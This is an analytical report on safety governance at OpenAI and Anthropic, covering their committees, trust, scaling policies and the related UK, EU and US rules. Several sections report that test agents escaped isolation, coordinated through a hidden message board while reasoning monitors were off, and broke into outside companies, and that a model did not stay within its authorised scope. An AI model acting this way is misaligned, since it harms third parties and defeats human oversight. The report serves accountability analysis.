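The committee nearly lost its purpose soon afterwards. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces OpenAI's effort to restructure to Altman's removal and return. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to separate the nonprofit fully from the business. The nonprofit would then fund work in health care, education and science. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, were already reviewing its plans because both states supervise charities.

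In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The same month, in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general that a petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations contained "serious misconceptions".

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The business is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and kept the committee as part of its own board. OpenAI accepted these terms in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar conditions.

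### What the committee can see and stop

Before OpenAI releases a major model, managers brief the committee on the safety tests. The committee also receives regular reports on technical assessments and on problems that appear after release, and it has regular contact with the safety and security teams. Kolter can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he must receive all the information those directors normally get.

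OpenAI's committee has better access to information than BP's safety committee had, but most of that information still comes from the people whose work it checks. Neither state's published terms require an outside assessor like the one that meets with Meta's privacy committee, or set a deadline for telling OpenAI's committee about an accident. Kolter's right to extra safety information covers what managers share with the company's directors, so it doesn't help him if managers don't tell either board.

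The committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. A contract between the Foundation and the company is supposed to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

The limits of this power are harder to establish. In September 2024, OpenAI said the committee had authority to delay a release "along with the full board". By February 2025, OpenAI (2025) described the committee as having that authority, without mentioning the board. OpenAI has not published the contract or the board resolution of 15 September 2024 that sets out the committee's powers.

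The published terms don't expressly let the committee withdraw a model that is already on sale, though a duty to add "mitigation measures" might allow this. The terms also leave it unclear whether the committee can halt work on a model that OpenAI is still training or testing. The committee oversees development as well as deployment, but its stated power to halt applies to releases.

On safety and security questions, directors of the company must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is the clearest break with ordinary company law. If a month's delay would cost OpenAI $2 billion in sales, the directors must ignore that loss when deciding, whereas a British director could treat it as the main consideration. The rule also applies to the committee's members when they act for the committee.

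Financial considerations can still affect safety and security decisions, though. A director could sincerely argue that humanity would be worse off if a less careful rival took the lead, or if OpenAI could not afford its safety research. OpenAI also has not publicly defined a "safety and security" decision. Not For Private Gain, a campaign run partly by lawyers, opposed the restructuring. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) criticizes the rule for not expressly covering other areas where profit and the mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

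The Foundation can remove directors of the company. So can two thirds of the company's shareholders, although shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Neither California's memorandum nor Delaware's summary of its conditions covers the removal of committee members. If the Foundation's board chooses its own committees, as boards usually do, its directors could replace Kolter. Nearly all of them also sit on the company's board. OpenAI must warn California before materially changing the committee's authority, but it isn't clear that replacing a troublesome member would count. Members of Meta's privacy committee have firmer protection against removal.

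### Two formal delays

The best evidence that the committee has changed decisions is Kolter's own testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes him as saying that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model. He said that on many other occasions, its requests for more information before a final review had caused a delay. He also testified that nobody had pushed back.

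Kolter testified under oath, but OpenAI had an interest in showing the court that its nonprofit was in charge. He did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. A three-day delay to finish a test would be much weaker evidence of the committee's authority than a two-month delay that let a competitor launch first. The lack of pushback may mean that managers respected the committee, or that it had not yet asked for anything expensive.

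The Associated Press asked Kolter in 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release, and he declined to answer because its proceedings were confidential. Outsiders learned about the delays only through the lawsuit.

### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on their hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Not For Private Gain reconstructs the events mainly from accounts that OpenAI and outside investigators published. OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents, meaning copies of its models working on separate tasks, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

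Warning signs appeared over two months. The agents had been leaving each other messages on an improvised board since 12 May, and a team at OpenAI noticed some of this but did not understand its significance. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. OpenAI's software for monitoring its models' reasoning was not running on these tests.

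Employees therefore made the important decisions before the attack, and an outside company, Hugging Face, disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI had not realised until then that its own models were responsible. It has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation, but not whether anyone told the committee about the message board, the responders' advice or the crashed server while there was still time to stop the tests.

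If nobody told the committee, it could not have used its power to halt in June, just as General Motors' senior leaders did nothing about the ignition switch because nobody had told them. If the committee did know and let the tests continue, it made a serious misjudgement. These failures call for different remedies, and the dates on the committee's papers would show which one occurred.

### The pauses and the two Astra models

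OpenAI paused some of its training and testing in August, when its next model, GPT-6 Astra, appeared to be approaching the Critical level for cyber capability. Critical is the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. The company restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that the company temporarily stopped training some of its most advanced models again in late September.

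Both accounts attribute these pauses to the company and don't mention the committee. The committee may have asked for them, approved them or heard about them afterwards. Outsiders probably had some influence too, since the August pause followed a public attack on another company, but nobody outside OpenAI appears to have had the power to order that pause.

OpenAI classified Astra as Critical and released it in September. Under its own plan, OpenAI should have updated the framework before any model reached that level, because the existing version specifies no safeguards for such models. Not For Private Gain pointed out shortly before the release that OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025 and was working out Astra's protections as it went along. OpenAI had announced in August that an update was coming.

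The committee may bear some responsibility for the late update. In 2024, OpenAI promised an integrated safety framework that the committee would approve. If the committee's approval right works as California describes it, OpenAI could not properly have released Astra over the committee's objection. But reports of the release do not show whether the committee voted, demanded changes or merely raised no objection.

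On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The public explanation came from management, and the article does not mention the committee.

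Managers who expect a committee to reject a model may withdraw it themselves, so no formal veto would be recorded. They may also withdraw a model because customers would hate it or because Congress is watching. Minutes showing that the committee raised questions about GPT-6.1 before Jain's team had decided what to do would support the first explanation.

### Harm to people who use ChatGPT

The Hugging Face breach harmed another company, but users can also come to harm in private conversations with ChatGPT. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility. In November 2025, lawyers filed seven more suits in California, four of them over deaths. Florida's attorney general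 has also sued, according to Not For Private Gain.

OpenAI published estimates of how common such conversations are on 27 October 2025, the date of the California memorandum. In a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users that month, so these shares come to 1.2 million and 560,000 people. At the same rates, the 900 million weekly users it reported in February 2026 would mean 1.35 million and 630,000.

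These numbers don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since some people in any population this large are in crisis. OpenAI also cautioned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure. The quality of the model's responses still matters a great deal at this scale, because if it answered badly for only one in every 1,000 of those 1.35 million people, 1,350 people a week would be affected.

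OpenAI announced an eight-member Expert Council on Well-Being and AI two weeks before it published the estimates. Its members study subjects such as psychology, psychiatry and children's use of technology. The council advises OpenAI on what healthy use looks like and can supply expertise that a director lacks, but it is not part of the board and can't stop a product. OpenAI said that it remained responsible for its own decisions.

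*The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* suggests that changes to how ChatGPT responds to users in a mental health crisis helped persuade the attorneys general not to challenge the restructuring. In the memorandum, OpenAI promised to keep reducing "risks to teens and others". The promise binds OpenAI as an organisation, but California did not ask it to name a director accountable for keeping it.

On the published evidence, no OpenAI director answers specifically for harm to ChatGPT's users, whereas an Australian bank must name an executive for each product. Kolter is the best candidate for that role, having told the Associated Press in 2025 that the committee's concerns included the effects of AI models on people's mental health. But neither state's published terms assign him that subject, and other directors could reasonably think it belongs to management.

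Checking a model before release is also a poor way to catch this harm. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken over long conversations, so a model might pass a test of short exchanges and then respond badly to somebody who has talked to it every night for months. A director responsible for users would need regular figures from after the release, such as how often ChatGPT responded badly to people at risk, with long conversations and teenagers counted separately. The committee receives reports on models after release, but OpenAI has not said whether they include such figures.

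### OpenAI's case and its critics' case

The OpenAI Foundation argues that people who are prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions make its governance stronger. Paul Christiano, whom it appointed in September 2026, is a good example. He led OpenAI's work on aligning AI with human intentions until 2021 and later evaluated models for the US government. With the appointment, he joined the committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board.

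Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A company that wanted an obedient committee would probably have picked someone else. OpenAI can also point to a year of scrutiny by two attorneys general, Kolter's two formal delays, and its decision to give up the revenue from GPT-6.1 Astra.

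When the restructuring went through, a critic named Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's later testimony partly rebuts this claim, but other criticisms have held up better. The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The Baker panel wanted an independent monitor for five BP refineries, while OpenAI's committee has to keep track of a company whose test agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files before anyone stopped them.

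Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a grantmaking organisation. That is an odd way to describe a body that can halt a release, though it may be fair as an account of who does the daily work.

Until Christiano arrived, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The agreements require at least one more such director by late October 2026. Christiano appears to satisfy Delaware's version, but California's refers to a "current" director, which might mean someone already on the board in 2025. The two directors who joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, sit on both boards and run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

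The Foundation also has money at stake. It received a 26% stake in the company, a holding then worth about $130 billion, and will get more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee towards speed. The mission-only rule forbids directors from considering this financial interest, but it would be very hard to prove that one had done so.

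Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for shelving the model but argues that a private company should not be the one to decide. A stronger committee wouldn't answer this objection, because it would still be part of OpenAI. The attorneys general are outside OpenAI and can enforce the agreements in court if directors neglect their duties. They regularly meet people from the company and the Foundation, but the agreements don't make them responsible for testing models before release.

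Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". OpenAI could provide such evidence in the report on its mission that it must publish at least once a year, the first of which is due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to disclose when the committee used its powers, what staff and money the committee has, and how it learned about this year's incidents. The date when someone first told Kolter about the agents' message board would be particularly useful.

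## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies mainly on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is outside the company and appoints directors, and on an executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is accountable for its safety policy. It has no single body like OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

### A trust with one share

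Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describe a group of experts in AI and ethics who would gradually gain the power to elect most of Anthropic's board. All three worked on the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the trust would have five trustees, none with a financial interest in the company.

The trust owns one Class T share. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the share lets the trust elect and remove certain directors, but it carries no right to profits and the trustees can't sell it. A trustee therefore gains nothing from the share if Anthropic rushes out a model.

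*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, explains that trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. This keeps investors from choosing the trustees, but it leaves the trustees to judge one another.

Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health, chairs the trust. *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust* (Stan, 2026) reports that Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* names two more members, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October.

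None of these four is known mainly for work on AI safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of AI companies, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not a safety body (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Shah has defended the wider range of backgrounds. When the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined, Anthropic quoted Shah as saying that the trust needed people who understood how AI was changing economies and the balance of power between nations. That knowledge is useful for choosing directors but less useful for judging whether a safety test was any good.

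The trust's appointees first made up a majority of the board in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, became a director. Anthropic listed seven directors at the time, including Jay Kreps. By 7 October, according to loops, Kreps was no longer among them and one of the trust's four seats was empty. The vacancy ended the trust's majority, leaving three directors from the trust and three others. Under the rules then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties.

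### What the stock-market listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed for investors in October, describes a jointly held share that gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The table compares who chose the directors just before the listing with who chooses them now.

| Seats | Before the listing | After the listing |
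|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ordinary shareholders | Shareholders, with 50.1% of votes held by the founders |
| 1 | Holders of preferred shares, mostly investors | Shareholders, with 50.1% of votes held by the founders |
| 3 | The trust | The trust |
| 1 | The trust (vacant in October) | The trust nominates, and the board's nominating committee must consent |

New investors can't outvote the founders, so the listing has given those investors little formal power over the board. The founders gained more power, because they now have the deciding vote on the seat that investors used to fill.

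The founders probably gained some influence over the seventh board seat too. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) lists it among four seats that the trust elects. But Head Topics reports that the trust needs the nominating committee's consent to fill the seat or remove its holder, and that the founders will probably control that committee. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to nominate directors. Anthropic used an exemption to include Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. At Facebook, the Federal Trade Commission allowed only independent directors to nominate directors.

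The seventh seat matters most in a serious dispute. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, so it has to act through directors. If the trustees lost confidence in Amodei after a reckless release, they could replace three directors on their own authority. If those three then voted to dismiss him and the three elected by shareholders voted to keep him, the seventh director would cast the deciding vote.

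Who can overrule the trust is harder to establish. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on AI Lab Watch that predates the filing, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, on terms Anthropic had not published. In October, loops found no such power in the company's certificate of incorporation. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required both the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of shares. He presumed that the trust agreement, which isn't public, lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

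Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if employees join them. Employees vote through a separate class of shares, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Employees who have pledged stock may care more about Anthropic's mission than most shareholders do. But OpenAI's staff sided with Sam Altman against the board in 2023, so employees are an uncertain safeguard against a popular chief executive.

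Both the founders' share and the employees' class eventually expire, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. Until then, its influence depends heavily on the directors it picks. Two of them, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee, KSL reports. Narasimhan runs a drug company, so he knows an industry that must satisfy a regulator before it sells its products, but that job also demands his time.

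### The executive who answers for the policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in September 2023, sets out which dangerous abilities the company looks for in its models and how it will guard against them. The 2025 version commits Anthropic to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer and to letting staff report possible breaches anonymously. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over as Responsible Scaling Officer from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, in October 2024.

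Under the 2025 policy, the officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model was safe enough to train further or release. The officer also received staff reports of non-compliance and had to tell the board about serious cases. A complaint about the officer could go to directors instead. An update that Anthropic (2023) published in March 2026 added more ways to report and let employees ask informally whether something might break the policy.

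This gives the officer authority over a launch and direct access to the people doing the work, which most champions and committees lack. A senior manager at a British bank has both, but a regulator can also fine that manager. The officer's duties come from a company policy, which sets no fine for neglecting them.

Kaplan is also one of the seven people behind the founders' controlling share, so when he checked Amodei's judgement, one founder was checking another. At the listing price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion. Head Topics reports that the founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. That weakens their personal motive to hurry, but it is still hard to tell a close colleague of many years to hold back a product.

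In its review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The second fault is more serious because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. It helps that Anthropic published these faults, but the company was judging its own mistakes when it concluded that every lapse posed minimal risk. It then doubled the permitted interval between tests to six months, giving the reasonable explanation that this would avoid rushed work.

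### One model's route to release

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher. A model with that ability would have crossed a threshold in the policy and triggered extra requirements.

Under the rules then in force, staff tested the model and wrote a capability report comparing the results with the threshold. Amodei and the officer made the decision, and the report then went to the board and the trust before the release. Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold. It admitted that this was becoming harder to establish with confidence and required assessments "more subjective than we would like", so it also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its users or developers.

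Who approves a model matters mainly when its test results don't show a clear pass or fail. The decision on Opus 4.6 depended on judgement, and the two people with the final say were both founders of Anthropic, which wanted to sell the model.

Version 3.0 of the policy replaced this procedure two weeks later. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports covering all its deployed models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that each report assesses both the overall risk and the marginal risk, which is the risk Anthropic adds to what other developers' models already make possible.

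Suppose existing models create a 2% chance each year that someone uses AI to cause a disaster, and a new Claude would raise it to 2.1%. The marginal risk looks small, even though the overall risk is alarming. If developers release 20 such models, justifying each by its small marginal risk, the chance reaches 4%.

As a safeguard, the policy requires the board and the trust to both approve any decision to go ahead that rests partly on marginal risk. This is the closest the trust comes to a veto over a release, and it partly answers the objection that trustees control appointments but not products. In April, version 3.2 of the policy let the trust request an outside review of a Risk Report, gave it approval over the choice of reviewer, and entitled it to regular briefings.

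A model like Opus 4.6 would therefore face more scrutiny today if its Risk Report relied on comparisons with rivals. If the report relied only on the model's own safety, the trustees could ask for a review, but none of the changes in Anthropic's log would let them refuse the release. Anthropic's staff write the reports, so they have a lot of influence over which kind of argument appears. The trust's new powers also depend on the policy, which Anthropic revised three times in the three months after version 3.0.

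### Dropping the promise to pause

Version 3.0 also dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the previous policy, the chief executive and the officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the trust. This made the same two people responsible for keeping an expensive pledge and for proposing its removal. The trust had no veto, and its appointees did not yet hold a majority of the board.

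A good argument for the change is that if Anthropic stops while less careful companies carry on, the world may be no safer and Anthropic will have less influence over what happens next. Anthropic takes a similar view of slowing down generally. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but thinks the rest of the effort to slow AI development has to involve the whole industry.

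But a company can make this argument whenever it has a serious competitor, which is also when a promise to pause would be most useful. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Head Topics that the real test of Anthropic's public purpose will come when it becomes costly. The pledge was one of the few commitments that specified such a cost in advance. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic can still pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, but the decision now depends on the people in charge rather than on a rule. That makes the trust's choice of directors more important.

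### The break-ins during testing

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured cybersecurity tests, in incidents going back to April. It disclosed a fourth case in September. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside parties and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

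These pauses show that the company will still stop some work even when no rule requires it. It isn't publicly clear whether the officer, the board or the trust asked for the pauses, or when each learned of the break-ins. The trust should have been receiving regular briefings from 29 April, so the briefing papers would show whether anyone warned the trustees about the tests. If Anthropic's managers had not yet noticed the problem, the briefings could not have helped. Requiring approval for releases would not have caught it either, because the harm happened during testing.

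Anthropic brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for an eight-week investigation of all four incidents. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile opinion column, argues that METR is too close to the company, citing old friendships and shared links to the effective altruism movement. Those ties are worth disclosing, but they don't show that METR will be lenient. It matters more who chose the investigator, and the column says Amodei did. The trust can approve the reviewers of Risk Reports, and giving it a similar say over who investigates accidents would make the choice more credible.

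### Trustees with nothing to gain

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $5.7 billion a month, according to The Tech Portal. Delaying an important model could cost it a good part of a month's sales. Investors, employees and founders would share that loss, but the trustees would not. Their financial independence is the best argument for the trust, because people who oversee a company usually work for it, own part of it or depend on those who do.

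The company's financial commitments make the arrangement harder to use. It has agreed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, with nearly $70 billion due within a year. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could afford a pause of several months. A much longer pause might threaten its survival. Even directors chosen by disinterested trustees would have to weigh that risk, because Anthropic's legal form requires them to balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, must ignore shareholders' interests when deciding safety questions.

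According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic has warned investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities even if this hurts the share price. The warning helps protect directors who choose caution, since shareholders can't easily claim they weren't told, but it doesn't require directors to be cautious. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Head Topics that the trust can hold Anthropic to account on safety only up to a point.

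Other critics object to the company's whole strategy. The day before the listing, Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a joint statement accusing Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. Better governance would satisfy these critics only if the trust appointed directors willing to stop that work. No public record shows that the trust has removed a director or refused an approval. In October, Anthropic declined to comment to Reuters on its governance. But it could publish the trust agreement and a yearly count of the approvals trustees gave and refused without revealing anything useful to a competitor.

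## Laws and pledges on who is responsible inside AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic designed their own arrangements for overseeing safety, but most of their competitors had put much less in writing when their policies were compared in 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety policies that 12 AI developers had published after promising to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. It found board-level oversight by a risk committee at only three of the companies.

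### Twelve policies on paper

Researchers at SaferAI scored each policy on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 25% for addressing it partially, 50% for moderate detail and 90% for excellent, comprehensive detail. Two people scored the policies first, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

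OpenAI scored 90% for oversight by a board committee. Its policy lets its Safety and Security Committee demand reports from managers, and lets the board reverse their decisions. Naver, a South Korean internet company, also scored 90%, because it gives the final decision to the board or its risk management committee. Anthropic scored 25%, because its board approved the policy and received reports but had no designated risk committee. The other nine companies scored 10% or less.

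A good score on this criterion can mean little, as Naver's result shows. The same policy scored 10% for how risk reports reach senior managers and the board, and 10% overall, the second-lowest total of the 12. The policy gives Naver's directors the final decision but barely describes how they would learn that a decision was needed.

These scores rate documents, and a company may do more or less than it publishes. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without the safety information its policy had promised. The Anthropic score is out of date because it rates the May 2025 policy, and the company now has a board committee for safety and risk. But outsiders usually have only the document to judge by, so it is fair to mark a company down for leaving things out.

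### Rules borrowed from online platforms

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 regulates services such as social networks and search engines, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, publishes codes of recommended measures under it. According to SCL's *Ofcom publishes final version of illegal harms guidance under Online Safety Act*, each provider should name a senior person accountable to its most senior governance body for complying with the duties on illegal content, reporting and complaints. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom publishes first illegal harms codes of practice* describes a similar measure in the draft codes on protecting children, along with a senior body's annual review of risk management.

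In *Volume 1 governance and risks management*, Ofcom said it had drawn these measures from sectors with a mature culture of governance, and that it was "not currently satisfied" that governance in technology companies was universally good enough. It expected the measures to improve governance materially. The FCA had similar hopes for its Consumer Duty champion but later had trouble showing what the champion had achieved.

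The person named under Ofcom's codes must answer to the company's board. Criminal liability under the Act is separate and much narrower. Ofcom can require a company to name a senior manager responsible for its reply to a demand for information. If the company withholds or falsifies the information, that manager commits an offence, punishable by up to two years in prison, unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent it. Managers can also face prosecution if they consent to or connive in the company's defiance of certain orders to protect children, or if their neglect leads to it.

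The Act punishes managers for obstructing or defying the regulator, but a manager who approves a badly designed product and then answers every question honestly commits no offence. The Senior Managers Regime goes further here, because regulators can fine an honest manager for carelessness, as happened to Carlos Abarca of TSB.

Article 41 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to have a compliance function that is independent of their operations. Its head is a senior manager who reports directly to the company's management body and can't be removed without that body's approval. This protects the head from dismissal by other managers, but not by the board. If the company breaks the Act, the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, but the fine does not fall on the compliance head.

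### Whether the platform rules reach ChatGPT

The UK government's *EM to Draft Amendments Illegal Content Codes* describes the two main kinds of service that the Online Safety Act covers. On a user-to-user service, people may encounter content that others have generated or shared. A search service is, or includes, a search engine.

ChatGPT can search the web, and its users can share conversations and build chatbots for others to use. Ofcom told AI companies in November 2024 that features like these can bring a chatbot within the Act. For those features, OpenAI should have a named person accountable to its board. This applies whatever ChatGPT's size, because the basic duties on illegal content cover every regulated service. LexBlog's *UK Online Safety Update* (2026) explains that the register of large services Ofcom published in July 2026 only adds to those duties.

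A private conversation with a chatbot fits the definitions badly, since no other user sees it and much of it involves no search. The lawsuits against OpenAI allege that harm took place in such conversations. A teenager who talks to a chatbot alone every night for months could be using a part of the service that the accountable person doesn't answer for. The British government promised in February 2026 to extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots, but a chatbot can do a lot of damage to someone in distress without producing anything illegal.

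In the EU, a search engine counts as very large if it has at least 45 million monthly users there. OpenAI reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025. The Article 41 duty starts four months after the Commission formally designates the service, not when the service passes the threshold.

### Four responsibilities in the EU code

The EU's AI Act applies to the models themselves, so it doesn't matter whether users can see one another's content. As Stelling and colleagues explain, developers of models that pose "systemic risk" can show that they comply by signing a code of practice and giving the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets its criteria. The Commission published the code in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security divides responsibility for these risks into four parts:

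- Oversight goes to a specific committee of the supervisory board, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body.
- Ownership goes to the executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research.
- Support and monitoring goes to at least one executive who does not run those activities, for example a chief risk officer.
- Assurance that the whole process is adequate goes to someone like a head of internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate.

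A small company can give the first job to a single director. Larger companies may choose another arrangement if it suits their structure, but a developer that follows all four points is presumed to have met this part of the code.

The third point, which is the most demanding, is that at a company that rushes out a model, the head of research and the person monitoring the risk should be different people, both senior enough to argue in front of the chief executive. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is also its chief science officer, so he would be an awkward choice for the monitoring role. Most of the 12 developers had nobody to consider for it. Eight scored 0% for having an executive risk officer, and only Anthropic scored above 25%.

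OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these four responsibilities. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

The Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the Act since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with revenue of $60 billion could owe $1.8 billion. These measures apply only to the company, so an executive who ignores a risk she is responsible for under the code can be penalized only by her employer.

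The code is still the closest thing AI developers have to a rule about who is responsible for what. But a company could comply on paper just by adding four names to an organisation chart. To check for more than that, the AI Office would need to ask what the monitoring executive has objected to and whether anything changed as a result.

### California and New York

American state laws focus on what developers must publish. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues caution that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

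The framework must describe the company's internal governance practices, but the law lets the company choose them. It doesn't require a named senior person or a board committee. The closest it comes to a board duty is its whistleblower rule. Large developers must let staff report dangers anonymously and must share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except anyone a report accuses. This gives directors information that managers didn't write, which could have helped BP's safety committee, but the law doesn't make any particular director responsible for reading it.

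Fining developers for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. A developer that skips a board committee review of a major release risks a fine only if it had promised to hold one. But the penalty is too small for this to matter much. At Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, a $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of sales.

New York came closer to requiring developers to name a responsible person. The version of its RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have made large developers designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after negotiating amendments that made it more like California's law and centred it on a published framework. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, like California's, creates no board role.

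### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The accord is the first document to ask American developers in general for a board committee on AI safety, but it has no legal force.

Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, relays reports by Semafor and Politico that Mark Zuckerberg had the idea for the accord and circulated the draft. The accord reportedly grew out of a conversation with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner a few days earlier. Representatives of Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the executives agreed to the accord, but neither company signed it.

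*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies should have internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and after release. The risks include cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into other people's systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor should each check that the controls work. An independent board committee should oversee the teams that run the controls, receive reports from the internal team and the auditor, and ensure that the company fixes the problems they find.

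The design is sensible in outline. If a model broke out of its test environment, the controls should detect it. If they failed, the internal team should notice, and if the team missed it too, the auditor should notice. The directors would hear from both the auditor and management.

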